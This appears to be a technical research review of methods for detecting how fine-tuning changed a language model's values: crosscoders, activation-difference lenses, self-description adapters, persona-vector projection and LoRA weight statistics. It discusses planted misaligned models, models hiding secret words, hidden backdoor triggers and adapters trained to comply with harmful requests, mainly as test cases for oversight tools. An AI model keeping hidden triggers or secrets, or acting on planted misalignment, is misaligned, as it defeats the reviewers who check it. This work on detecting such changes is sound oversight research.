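Kassem and colleagues tested ten planted-change models, each trained to have a known change. Six gave misaligned answers after training on bad advice, two had learned a false fact, one hid a secret word and one had come to prefer cats. For each model, they took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norms. They counted a success if steering with one of these latents produced the expected behaviour and the texts that most strongly activated that latent matched the planted change.

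The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. Designated shared features, an earlier method by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues that sets aside some latents as shared, succeeded on six. BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four, although for one of the two versions the paper names five models but counts four. Of the four models that designated shared features missed, three are misaligned versions of Llama and one was taught a false fact about baking, so the Delta-Crosscoder's advantage over that method covers only two kinds of change. The comparison also leaves out Dedicated Feature Crosscoders.

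The researchers knew what they were looking for, which made the right latent easier to recognise. In a blind check, they gave GPT-5.2 the texts that most activated the latent and two steered replies, and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. It did about as well as the activation difference lens, except on the preference for cats, where it did worse. The lens reads the differences between activations more directly.

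The paper claims a false-positive rate of 0%, but this figure counts planted changes that the method missed, which are normally called false negatives. In most models only the top-ranked latent had any effect, so two of the three candidates were false positives in the usual sense. Checking them takes a reviewer little effort when there are only three candidates. The paper also compares two identical copies of Llama, and no latent stood out, with all relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506. A placebo fine-tune would be a harder test, because its activations would differ from the base model's.

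### A false fact about abortion

The planted change closest to a political value concerned a vote on abortion in Kansas. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had been fine-tuned on 40,000 synthetic documents claiming that voters there had accepted an abortion ban, which they had rejected. One latent in the Delta-Crosscoder fired on words such as "abortion", "Kansas", "majority" and "turnout". Adding the latent's direction made the fine-tuned model claim that voters had approved the measure, even when the prompt had nothing to do with abortion, and subtracting it suppressed the claim. When Kassem and colleagues left the synthetic documents out of the crosscoder's training data, subtracting the direction no longer suppressed the claim.

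This is evidence that the method can find a change on a political subject, but not that it can find a change in values, because a model can be wrong about the vote whether it favours or opposes a ban. A reviewer who saw only the latent's top words might wrongly report that the model's view of abortion had changed. The planted signal was also very strong, since the documents, at about 500 tokens each, contained some 20 million tokens supporting one claim. A community's examples will rarely be so repetitive.

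The model that preferred cats had learned this preference from sequences of numbers that never mentioned animals. The method found a latent that fired on both cats and numbers. Steering the base model with this latent had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. When asked about favourite animals, the steered model expressed affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats, so the latent did not isolate the preference for cats. If values behave more like this preference than like the false fact, a latent may reveal which subject a fine-tune changed the model's views on, but not which position the model now takes.

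### No test yet on a sincere fine-tune

A limited literature search found no crosscoder study of a model that a community had sincerely trained on its own values. Such a model would probably differ from its base far less than Qwen differs from Llama, but the differences might involve more subjects than those caused by a planted fact.

The closest study of ordinary fine-tuning is *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* by Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026). They trained LoRA adapters for three small models with six preference methods, then used crosscoders to compare each fine-tuned model with its starting model. They sorted latents by each model's share of the decoder norm and by the angle between the two decoder vectors.

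In the Llama and Qwen models, DPO was linked to a rotation of shared latents, and ORPO, another preference method, to weaker activations related to the preferences. Searching only for latents exclusive to one model would miss such a rotation. A method's effects also varied between model families, so a result for one base model may not apply to another.

The study can't show whether crosscoders detect values, because it used UltraFeedback, where the preferred and rejected answers usually take almost the same stance. Some of the changes may also reflect damage to the model, since Llama's average score on a conversation test fell from 6.33 to 2.12 after ORPO training.

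### Why a latent gives no amount

Suppose two congregations each train a model, and a crosscoder finds a latent for duty to parents in both, with the same relative norm of 0.98. In one model the latent fires whenever someone asks for family advice, and in the other only when the text quotes scripture. The first model's advice may have changed far more, despite the equal norms. Multiplying the latent's strength by the length of its decoder vector and averaging over many texts would distinguish the two models. But this measures distance in activation space, which may not match the change in the answer, because later layers may amplify a small distance or cancel a large one.

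The number of related latents depends on dictionary size as well as the loss. When Kassem and colleagues enlarged the dictionary from about 20,000 latents to 114,000, they found about six related latents instead of one or two.

The results of steering depend on its strength. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's main tests, a strength of 1 adds the latent at every token, at the highest activation they had recorded, which ordinary text would rarely produce. Steering also works on models that don't normally show the behaviour. The base model rejected the false claim about Kansas without steering, but endorsed it when Kassem and colleagues added the latent's direction. Steering can therefore show that a model is able to produce an answer, but it doesn't measure how often the model does so without steering.

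To measure how much a latent contributes to a shift in values, the reviewer has to go back to the survey answers. Suppose the fine-tune's answers on duty to parents have moved 0.9 steps from the base model's, and the shift falls to 0.3 when the reviewer removes the latent. The latent then accounts for 0.6 steps on those questions, but that number may not apply to other questions. The effects of several latents also may not add up, because removing one can change the effects of the others.

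Bhatia and colleagues' models would be a good test of whether latents can predict how much a fine-tune changed, because training Llama to support immigration had a large effect with DPO and none with PPO. A researcher could train a crosscoder on each fine-tune and its base, then check whether the latents about immigration contribute more in the DPO model than in the PPO model. If they don't, the size of a latent's contribution is a poor guide even to which of two fine-tunes changed more.

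## Activation differences and models that describe their own changes

A crosscoder takes too much compute for a first check on every fine-tune, but three other methods need less. The activation difference lens turns the average difference between two models' activations into words. Diff interpretation tuning trains an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about its own training. Projection measures how far fine-tuning has moved a model along a direction that researchers have already linked to a trait.

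### The average difference on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through a base model and its fine-tune. They kept the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each text, and for each position j they calculated

δ_j = h_j^ft − h_j^base

They then averaged δ_j over all the texts, which mostly cancels out what is specific to one text and leaves what fine-tuning adds regardless of subject. This takes only 50,000 tokens, far fewer than a crosscoder needs, and doesn't require training a dictionary.

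Two techniques turn the averaged difference vector into words. The logit lens treats the vector as if it came from the model's last layer and lists the tokens it would make most probable. Patchscope, which usually gives clearer results, uses a prompt of repeated pairs ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") that ends in a question mark. The researchers replace the activation at the question mark with the vector, and the model tends to continue with a word for what the vector represents. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

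The researchers also steer the fine-tune by adding the vector while it answers 20 everyday prompts, at the highest strength that keeps the text coherent. When they ask the financial model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it writes about tripling the risk to make returns.

### How much the lens helps an investigator

Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 models with planted changes, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned a false fact, six gave misaligned answers after training on bad advice, six kept a word secret in a guessing game, and one expressed a love of cats. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training.

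The researchers used a language model as an investigator so that they would not have to judge the tokens themselves. The investigator received the tokens and the steered answers, could send a limited number of prompts to the base and fine-tuned models, and then described what the fine-tune had been trained on. A second language model, which was given the correct answer, graded the description from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of models with planted changes that reached each grade.

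| Investigator | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| GPT-5 with the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| GPT-5, chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Chat (weaker) with the lens | 5 | 97% | 60% |
| GPT-5 Chat (weaker), chat only | 50 | 12% | 6% |

The paper reports that the lens made the investigator more than twice as good at identifying the broad objective (91% against 39%) and over 30 times better on specific details (30% against 1%). The first ratio is solid, but the second is less reliable because it divides by a number close to zero, and it was only ten with the weaker investigator. The weaker investigator ran only once per model, which may be why it did better with the lens than GPT-5 did.

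A grade of 2 also doesn't require much. For a false fact, the investigator only had to name the core topic. For bad advice, it had to name the subject or notice that the advice was bad. The equivalent for the congregation's model would be "trained on family matters", and a reader couldn't tell from that whether the model now gives duty to parents more or less weight.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, reran the test on three of the misaligned models. The lens averaged a grade of 3.55, compared with 1.80 for a chat-only investigator with five prompts. Activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations, averaged 3.18. Natural language autoencoders, which write a free-form description of an activation, averaged 2.67. A different group thus found a similar advantage for the lens, although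 with the original grading procedure and only three models.

The words need a control, like every other measurement of a fine-tune. One autoencoder in Blasi Núñez and colleagues' study kept producing "book", whatever the model's secret word was. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a control for each model with a planted change, using the same prompts with normal answers. Two of their results had looked like detections until they checked the controls. A reviewer should therefore also run the lens on a placebo fine-tune and on other communities' models, and disregard words that recur across them.

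### A preference learned from numbers

The model that loved cats is a useful test case because nobody could have found the preference by reading its training data. It came from subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model is told to have a trait and then writes unrelated data, such as number sequences, and a "student" model trained on that data picks up the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) says that Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B.

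Patchscope's top ten tokens for this model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", whereas a lens that only repeated the subject of the training data would have returned digits. The investigator worked out that the model loved cats without prompting it. This is the best evidence that the lens can detect a preference as well as a topic. But it comes from one model, which Minder and colleagues chose because no other open model reliably showed the preference it was supposed to learn. Loving cats is also much simpler than a view on what children owe their parents.

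Liu and colleagues passed political leanings from a teacher model to a student model through answers to maths problems. Those leanings would be a harder test, and closer to what a community might pick up by accident.

### Why the trace appears, and when it fades

A model trained on false facts about baking shows signs of baking even in the first few words of a text about something else. Minder and colleagues think this is overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its training loss by representing baking all the time.

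They tested this on three small models by undoing the change along one direction only:

h̃ = P h^base + (I − P) h^ft, where P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

P keeps only an activation's component along the averaged difference δ̄. The modified model therefore uses the base model's value in that direction and the fine-tune's values in all others. All three models became worse at predicting their training documents. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the constant signal was useful only on the training data. The result for the third, Gemma, was unclear because its activations had moved so far that replacing almost any part of them did some damage.

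If overfitting is the cause, more varied training data should weaken the trace. The researchers added ordinary web text to 40,000 documents about a false fact. Adding 4,000 texts weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000 the investigator's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. The added text also made Llama learn the false fact less well, but this effect was much smaller in Qwen and Gemma.

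Adding ordinary chat data to the bad advice also weakened the trace, but the misaligned behaviour persisted, so a weak trace is not evidence of a small change.

Broad training leaves even fainter traces in the activation differences. When Minder and colleagues compared pretrained models with their developers' chat versions, they found no clear trace in two of three pairs. In the third, the "relevant" tokens were seven Chinese phrases such as "on this basis". Three models adapted to interpret biomedical, food and satellite images showed faint traces. On these three models, the investigator with the lens and no prompts still did better than a chat-only investigator with 50 prompts. It lost this advantage when it could send five prompts, because it got sidetracked describing imaginary images to a model that couldn't see them.

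### Is community data narrow enough?

A limited literature search found no test of the lens on a model that a community trained on its own values. Community training sets probably range from very broad to quite narrow. UlizaLlama's Kiswahili training is closer to the broad end than to a narrow set such as 40,000 documents about one vote in Kansas. If a congregation trained a model on a few thousand answers in religious language, that set would be nearer the narrow end, so the lens might well return "faith" or "prayer".

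That would be correct but not very informative. Suppose only one answer in 20 is about parents. Representing duty to parents on every text would help the model on those answers but hurt it on the rest, so training is unlikely to make that signal constant. If the overfitting explanation is right, the lens mostly shows what all the examples have in common, which could be religion, a poetic style or a standard greeting, and the values that changed could be missing from the list.

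Minder and colleagues also found that training on fewer documents weakened the trace, although the model learned the false fact less well too. Graham and colleagues shifted GPT-4.1's political positions with 50 to 200 examples, so a community might change its model's values with a training set too small to leave a readable trace. Communities may also mix in general conversations to keep their model fluent, which has the same effect on the lens as the added web text.

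The reviewer can make the lens more sensitive by using text on the community's subject. In the guessing-game models, Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that prompts about the hidden word shifted activations roughly three to five times as much as neutral prompts did. For the congregation, the reviewer could average the difference over several hundred family dilemmas and subtract the placebo's average difference on the same dilemmas. But the reviewer would then need some idea beforehand of what changed, and not needing one is the lens's main advantage.

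Reading outputs instead of activations doesn't solve this problem. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, Minder and colleagues, 2026) lists the tokens whose scores the fine-tune raises most often on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues found this method as good as any other on their unmodified test models, but they also found that both it and the lens can easily miss a change that doesn't show up on ordinary text.

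### Asking the fine-tune about its own training

A list of words still needs interpretation, and it would be simpler to ask the model what changed. Fine-tuned models usually can't say. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a LoRA adapter to make them answer. Their method, diff interpretation tuning, starts with many fine-tunes M_1 to M_n of the same base model, each with a known correct answer y_i to a question q, such as "What topic were you trained on?" Training adjusts a single adapter A to minimise

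−(1/n) Σ log p(y_i | q, M_i with A added)

The fine-tunes stay fixed, so the adapter has to learn something general about how a weight change relates to its description, which it can then apply to a fine-tune it wasn't trained on.

In the main experiment, each fine-tune talked about a particular topic, such as American basketball, only if the user's message began with a secret code. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 of these, trained the adapter on 4,660 and tested it on the other 100. In another experiment, each fine-tune was trained on 100 invented news stories that expanded on one headline, and the adapter had to recover the headline. They used 8,760 fine-tunes for training and 100 for testing. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

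| Base model and fine-tunes tested | Adapter trained on topics | Adapter trained on headlines | No adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Qwen3-4B, headlines | 1.25 | 4.22 | 1.00 |
| Gemma3-4B, hidden topics | 4.82 | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| Gemma3-4B, headlines | 1.08 | 4.56 | 1.00 |

The grades measure similarity to the right answer, so 4.76 doesn't mean 95% accuracy. They are still impressive, because a method that asked the Qwen models 20 ordinary questions and had another model guess the topic scored only 1.38. The topic adapter also worked on LoRA fine-tunes of higher rank than those in its training set. On fine-tunes that changed all the weights, the adapter did worse for Qwen3-4B but remained strong for Gemma3-4B.

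However, an adapter trained on one kind of change scored about the same on the other kind as no adapter. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters specifically to recover the secret codes, but across five models the adapters got none of the 500 codes right. This is no better than chance, since guessing three digits at random would get an average of 0.5 codes right.

Applying the method to values would require many fine-tunes with known value changes, all built on the same base model as the community models. These could be trained on answers that a language model writes from many different moral positions. Each fine-tune should be labelled with its measured value shift rather than the intended one. When Bhatia and colleagues used PPO to train Llama to support immigration, its stance didn't change, so labelling that model "supports immigration" would train the adapter on a false label.

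The family should also include placebo fine-tunes labeled "no change". Otherwise the adapter may learn to report a change in every model, and produce a fluent answer even when nothing changed. Real fine-tunes change many things at once, while each model in these experiments had one topic or headline and was asked one fixed question.

All this preparation makes sense only if many communities share a base model. After that, each new fine-tune costs one question.

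### Movement along a known direction

A reviewer who already knows which trait to look for can measure it more directly. For the congregation, the reviewer would collect pairs of texts, one that accepts a duty towards parents and one that rejects it. The average activation on the accepting texts minus the average on the rejecting texts gives a direction v. The fine-tune's movement along it is

s = δ̄ · v / ‖v‖

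where δ̄ is again the average difference between the two models, this time on texts the reviewer has chosen. When the trait belongs to a model's character, researchers call v a persona vector. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues used such representations to control character traits during fine-tuning.

The sign of the result can show whether the model moved towards the trait or away from it. The size is in arbitrary units, but it can be compared with the distance between the accepting and rejecting texts. Suppose the base model's average position along the direction is 2.0, the congregation's model is at 3.5 and the placebo is at 2.3. The congregation's model has moved 1.5 units and the placebo 0.3, a difference of 1.2. If the accepting and rejecting texts are 6 units apart, the fine-tune has moved a fifth of that distance after subtracting the placebo's movement.

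This comparison is valid only if the direction means the same thing in both models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some reason to think it does. Directions extracted from early versions of OLMo 3 7B, before any instruction tuning, still steered the finished assistant on the four traits tested. Community fine-tuning usually changes a model less than the training between those early versions and the finished assistant. The reviewer can also calculate the direction separately in the base model and the fine-tune and check that the two are nearly the same.

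It is less certain how well the movement predicts behaviour. A limited literature search found no figure for this in community fine-tunes. Successful steering doesn't show how well the movement predicts behaviour, for the same reason as with crosscoder latents.

The models that Nie and colleagues fine-tuned on changed value ratings would be a good test of projection. Qwen's verdicts on personal conflicts shifted with the new ratings for security but not for conformity. If its activations moved equally far along the security and conformity directions, projection would be measuring the model's survey answers rather than its conduct.

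### Are there directions for the values in surveys?

Researchers have found directions for several broad values. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) trained a linear classifier to tell texts that express a value from texts that don't, and used its weights as the direction. When the researchers decoded the directions into tokens, the one for "achievement" gave words such as "perseverance", and the one for "hedonism" gave "indulge" and "treats". Both values are among Schwartz's ten.

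*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) used short moral scenarios to build directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and another for social norms as a control. The limited search found no equivalent directions for positions on WVS or Pew questions, such as whether children should follow their parents' wishes.

Related values may also have overlapping directions. Suppose fine-tuning moved the activations 5 units along the religion direction and in no other direction, and the cosine between the religion and duty directions is 0.8. The reviewer would measure a movement of 5 × 0.8 = 4 along the duty direction, although nothing specific to duty had changed. Fitting both directions at once would give 5 for religion and 0 for duty, but only if the reviewer had thought to include religion. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026)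 calculates these cosines for six moral foundations, and a reviewer should do the same before interpreting any one projection.

Directions for different values can overlap in ways that are hard to anticipate. *Value Entanglement* (2026) found that some models conflate moral value with grammatical and economic value. Its direction for morality tracked human moral ratings, so passing that test doesn't show that a direction responds only to morality. Training on carefully edited prose might therefore move a community's model along a "moral" direction partly because its grammar improved.

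### What the reviewer has to know first

Suppose the congregation's training also unintentionally made its model more hostile to strikes. Projection would reveal this only if someone had built a direction for attitudes to labour disputes. Diff interpretation tuning would probably need a labelled family that included such changes. The lens needs neither, but it would reveal the hostility only if the hostility affected the model's activations on ordinary text. A side effect found in a few training examples probably wouldn't affect them.

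The lens takes little enough compute to run on every submission, and any unexpected word it returns gives the reviewer a subject to test with survey questions and free-form prompts. An empty result isn't a reason to run fewer tests. Projection is more useful once the reviewer has chosen a topic, because it adds a signed measurement of the activations to compare with the shift in the answers. If the answers have moved towards duty and the activations haven't, the direction may be a poor measure of duty, or the model may have learned the survey format without changing how it represents the subject.

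## What weight deltas and adapter statistics can say about values

Weight deltas take the least compute to examine, because a reviewer can calculate statistics from the adapter file without running either model. Even the activation difference lens requires running both models on text. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses five statistics to look for hidden triggers: the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, concentration, spectral entropy and kurtosis. A sixth statistic, cosine similarity, compares two deltas.

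### Six statistics on a small matrix

Suppose a delta D has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). When the layer receives activations a, the fine-tune's output differs from the base model's by Da.

The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of the delta. It is the square root of the sum of the delta's squared entries, here √10, or about 3.16.

Singular value decomposition splits a delta into simple parts:

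ΔW = Σ σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

Part k responds to activations in the direction v_k and adds to the output in the direction u_k, with strength σ_k, its singular value. D has singular values 3 and 1. It adds (3, 3) to the output for the activations (1, 1), but only (1, −1) for the activations (1, −1).

Concentration is the largest singular value divided by the sum of all of them, which is 0.75 for D. Spectral entropy is −Σ π_k log π_k, where π_k is each singular value's share of that sum. It is 0 if only one singular value is nonzero, and log r if r singular values are equal and the rest are zero. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

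The cosine similarity of two deltas is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their norms. It is 1 for deltas that point in the same direction and −1 for deltas that point in opposite directions.

| Delta | Rows | Norm | Singular values | Concentration | Entropy | Kurtosis | Cosine with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 3.16 | 3, 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 |
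| −D | (−2, −1), (−1, −2) | 3.16 | 3, 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1 | −1 |
| 2D | (4, 2), (2, 4) | 6.32 | 6, 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 |
| E | (2, −1), (−1, 2) | 3.16 | 3, 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.60 |
| F | (3.16, 0), (0, 0) | 3.16 | 3.16, 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.33 | 0.63 |

D and −D match on every statistic except the cosine, even though D adds (3, 3) to the output and −D subtracts it. If D moves the congregation's model towards duty to parents, −D pushes the same layer's output in the opposite direction. The final answers need not be exact opposites, because the later layers are not linear, but we can't tell the direction of a value change from the first five statistics.

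They can't show its content either. E has the same five statistics as D, but it responds most strongly to (1, −1), the activations to which D barely responds.

### One adapter, many possible files

A LoRA file contains the matrices B and A, not their product. If the reviewer calculates statistics on B and A separately, the results depend on how training divided the delta between them. Suppose B equals the delta D and A is the 2×2 identity matrix. Doubling B and halving A leaves BA unchanged, so the model gives the same answers, but the norm of B rises from 3.16 to 6.32.

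Reversing the sign of both B and A leaves their product BA unchanged. If a reviewer joins the entries of B and A into one vector, the cosine between the original and reversed versions is −1, even though both versions change the model in the same way. More generally, replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix G.

Calculating the statistics on BA solves this problem. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compares adapters this way and reports average cosines between adapters of 0.46 for knowledge reasoning and 0.25 for search tasks. The reviewer must also include the constant factor that multiplies BA, since it changes the size of the effect.

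Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, compute the singular values and directions of BA without forming BA itself. They factor B into Q_B R_B and Aᵀ into Q_A R_A, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular and have length 1. The product R_B R_Aᵀ has the same singular values as BA but is only r × r, or 8 × 8 at rank 8. Multiplying its left singular directions by Q_B and its right ones by Q_A gives the singular directions of BA. In their timing test, this took 0.8 milliseconds per matrix, compared with 73 milliseconds for decomposing BA directly.

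W2T then feeds the singular values and directions into a small neural network that learns to predict an adapter's attributes. In the table, AUROC is the chance that an adapter with an attribute scores higher than one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. GLNet is an earlier method whose network is designed to handle the ambiguity of B and A.

| What the network predicts | Measure | Best network using raw B and A | GLNet | W2T |
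|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in the training text | AUROC | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Facial features in the training photos | AUROC | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy on a science test | Rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The emotion result is the most relevant to values, but it is weak. It may underestimate what a community fine-tune would reveal, because each of the 20,000 adapters was trained on a single text. The science result is impressive, with an average error of 0.3 percentage points. But the 10,000 science adapters differed in learning rate and number of passes through the data, so the network's predictions may partly reflect how intensively each was trained.

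Predicting value shifts from adapter weights would require thousands of adapters whose value shifts had already been measured, probably all built on the communities' base model. Han and colleagues tested transfer only between two closely related versions of an image generator. They advise against treating such predictions as definitive judgements of a model's capabilities or safety.

### Comparing a delta with a reference

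The cosine can show which way a model's values moved if the reviewer compares its delta with one whose meaning is known. For the congregation, the reviewer could train two reference adapters on the same questions, one with answers that accept a duty to parents and one with answers that reject it. Subtracting the second delta from the first removes what they share, such as the language and the answer format.

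Suppose learning Kiswahili contributes a delta L with the rows (0, 3) and (0, 0), and accepting the duty contributes V with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). The two references are L + V and L − V, and their difference is 2V. Suppose two communities' deltas are also L + V and L − V. Their cosine with each other is 0.8 because most of each delta comes from learning the language, so they look alike. Their cosines with the reference difference are 0.32 and −0.32, and the opposite signs show that the communities moved in opposite directions on the duty.

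In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) give some evidence that weights contain a component for a particular belief. They trained each adapter on about 340 short replies reacting to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the viewpoint of someone with one of six beliefs about themselves: worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, and incapable or capable. In all ten models tested, the trained belief became 14 to 24 percentage points more common in answers to kinds of questions that the training had not covered.

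The researchers then removed the part of the delta specific to an adapter's belief. The test included three negative beliefs and three positive ones. The score counts only the times a model chose a belief from the same set as its trained belief, and measures how often it chose the trained one, so chance is 33.3%.

| Model | Full adapter | Own belief's component removed | Another belief's component removed |
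|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 44.8% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.5% | 43.4% | 49.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 49.8% | 46.5% | 49.6% |

Removing the component eliminated between a fifth and two fifths of the excess over chance, while removing another belief's component did little. This is good evidence that the component affects answers, but most of the belief remained. A self-belief is also much narrower than a community's views. Neutral adapters, trained on unemotional replies to the same events, raised choices of "worthy" by 14 to 24 points. Researchers who build a reference from only one side, without subtracting its opposite, could therefore mistake a side effect of training for a value.

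A persona vector can also serve as the reference. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) measured how much of a weight update lay along a persona vector for misalignment. For a Qwen2.5 model with a LoRA adapter trained on insecure code, the share was 3.7 times what chance would produce. The sign of the projection shows whether the update points along the vector or against it. When the researchers trained all the weights on insecure code, the update was spread out instead, so whether the same data leaves a detectable pattern in the weights can depend on the training method.

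### Why a low cosine can mislead

Two adapters that learned the same thing can have weight deltas with a cosine similarity close to zero. LoRA training normally starts with B at zero and A at random values. *Mostly Reading* (2026) considers two adapters that receive the same gradient G for the full weight matrix, while each A stays near its own random start. Training then gives each adapter a delta roughly proportional to G AᵀA, which keeps only the part of G that lies in the row space of that adapter's A.

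Under these assumptions, the expected cosine between the two adapters is about r/d, where r is the rank and d is the number of inputs to the matrix. For rank 8 and 4,096 inputs, that is 0.002. The cosine can rise well above this only if the two A matrices started out the same or move towards shared directions during training.

Two such adapters can still have very similar effects. Wu and colleagues found that adapters trained from different seeds changed the activations in nearly the same direction, with cosines of 0.97 to 0.98. A reviewer should therefore train at least two copies of each reference with different seeds. If the copies' weight deltas have a cosine near zero with each other, a low cosine between a reference and the community's delta is not evidence that their effects differ.

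The training method also affects how similar two adapters look. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on reasoning data with eight different losses, all with the same seed. Supervised fine-tuning and two close variants had cosine similarities of about 0.97 with one another, but DPO's similarity to each of them was only about 0.06. A reviewer who compared a community's DPO adapter with a supervised reference might see little similarity even if both were trained toward the same position.

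### Monitoring the strongest directions

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a method that needs no reference. It takes the output directions u_k with the 20 largest singular values from each of two weight matrices per layer, for a total of 40 directions per layer. It then runs ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and records the highest and lowest cosine between the model's activations and each direction. The method flags a later text if its activations have a cosine outside the recorded range for any direction.

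Their main tests used models with hidden triggers. The paper says the method flagged 93% to 100% of the triggered replies across nine set-ups, with false alarms below 1%, but its own results include one set-up at 67%. The researchers attribute this lower rate to trigger words that were common in the ordinary conversations. The method also detected 36% to 95% of questions on topics that models had been trained to forget.

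If the reviewer has n ordinary texts and t directions, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n, because each new text has a small chance of setting a new high or low on each direction. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the limit is 2.6% after 100,000 texts and 0.26% after a million.

Reading the texts with the highest and lowest cosines for a direction can suggest what a fine-tune is about. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, and GPT-5.1 summarised the ten texts at each extreme for every direction. The summaries mentioned politics for six of Qwen's directions (0.5%) and for none of OLMo's or Llama's. One summary began "Mostly Chinese political essays".

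That identifies a subject but doesn't show which position the model takes on it. The researchers note that Qwen reflects the Chinese government's stance on questions such as Taiwan, but they know this from its answers. The sign of a direction is also arbitrary, since negating both u_k and v_k leaves the delta unchanged. To find out which way the model moved, the reviewer has to compare the two models' outputs on the extreme texts.

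An empty result is also weak evidence. Between 1.7% and 3.7% of OLMo's fine-tuning data was political, yet none of its directions had a political summary. The number of directions for a behaviour is a poor measure of how often the model shows it. OLMo had one direction for emoji and Llama had two, but OLMo used emoji in 26% of test replies and Llama in 6%. Like a crosscoder, the method can only find behaviour that appears in the text the reviewer supplies.

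### Does a larger delta mean a larger change in answers?

A limited literature search found no test of whether the distance between two models' weights predicts the difference in their survey answers or stances. The closest study, *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026), examined 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B. Eight were trained with DPO to prefer harmful answers, and six to prefer unhelpful ones. Ten "healthy" adapters were trained on good answers with supervised fine-tuning. Another ten were made by writing steering directions into the weights without training, and four were DPO adapters from a pilot study.

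The norm rose with the number of training steps for both kinds of DPO adapter and did not distinguish them, but the direction of the delta did. Paul found that the main axis along which the DPO deltas differed separated the two kinds perfectly and was unrelated to the length of training. This is the best evidence here that deltas carry information about what a model learned. But the two kinds also used different prompts, so the axis may reflect the subject of the data rather than the preference taught. A better test would use the same prompts with the preferred answers reversed, as Bhatia and colleagues did when they trained models to support or oppose immigration.

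Paul also trained a classifier to recognise unhealthy adapters from their weights. Across 24 of the models, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often each model complied with harmful requests. Paul says this correlation mainly reflects the boundary between healthy and unhealthy adapters. That boundary also separates adapters trained with supervised fine-tuning from those trained with DPO, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the training method. It classified the adapters trained to be unhelpful as unhealthy with just as much confidence, although they complied with harmful requests only 4 percentage points more often than the healthy ones.

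Among the adapters trained to prefer harmful answers, the norm had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with harmful compliance. Those adapters differed mainly in how long they had trained. A norm can therefore rank fine-tunes that share a purpose and a training recipe, but two communities seldom share both. In Paul's pilot study, an adapter's behaviour differed most after 600 steps, yet its norm was then within 4% of the healthy average.

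Weight changes are also only weakly linked to other kinds of behaviour. *RL's Razor* (2025) tested what predicts forgetting, the loss of skill on tasks outside the training. Measures of weight change scored between 0.34 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect prediction, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the outputs of the base and fine-tuned models scored 0.96. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 for the output measure in a different set-up.

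A model can lose a behaviour while the weight edit that produced it stays almost intact. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) edited a model's weights to build in a behaviour, then fine-tuned the model on other data. The behaviour sometimes reverted substantially, but the fine-tuning undid only 0.4% of the original edit on average and never more than 2%. Checking only whether the edit is still present could therefore miss a change in behaviour.

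Several things besides values change the statistics of a community's delta:

- A higher learning rate or more training steps usually increases the norm. A larger dataset often means more steps.
- Rank sets the limits of some statistics. The highest possible entropy is log r, or 2.08 at rank 8 and 4.16 at rank 64, so a reviewer should divide by log r before comparing adapters.
- Some communities train only a few matrices per layer and others train nearly all of them, which affects any total.
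- Learning a new language may need a far larger delta than changing a few moral judgements, as in the example with L and V.

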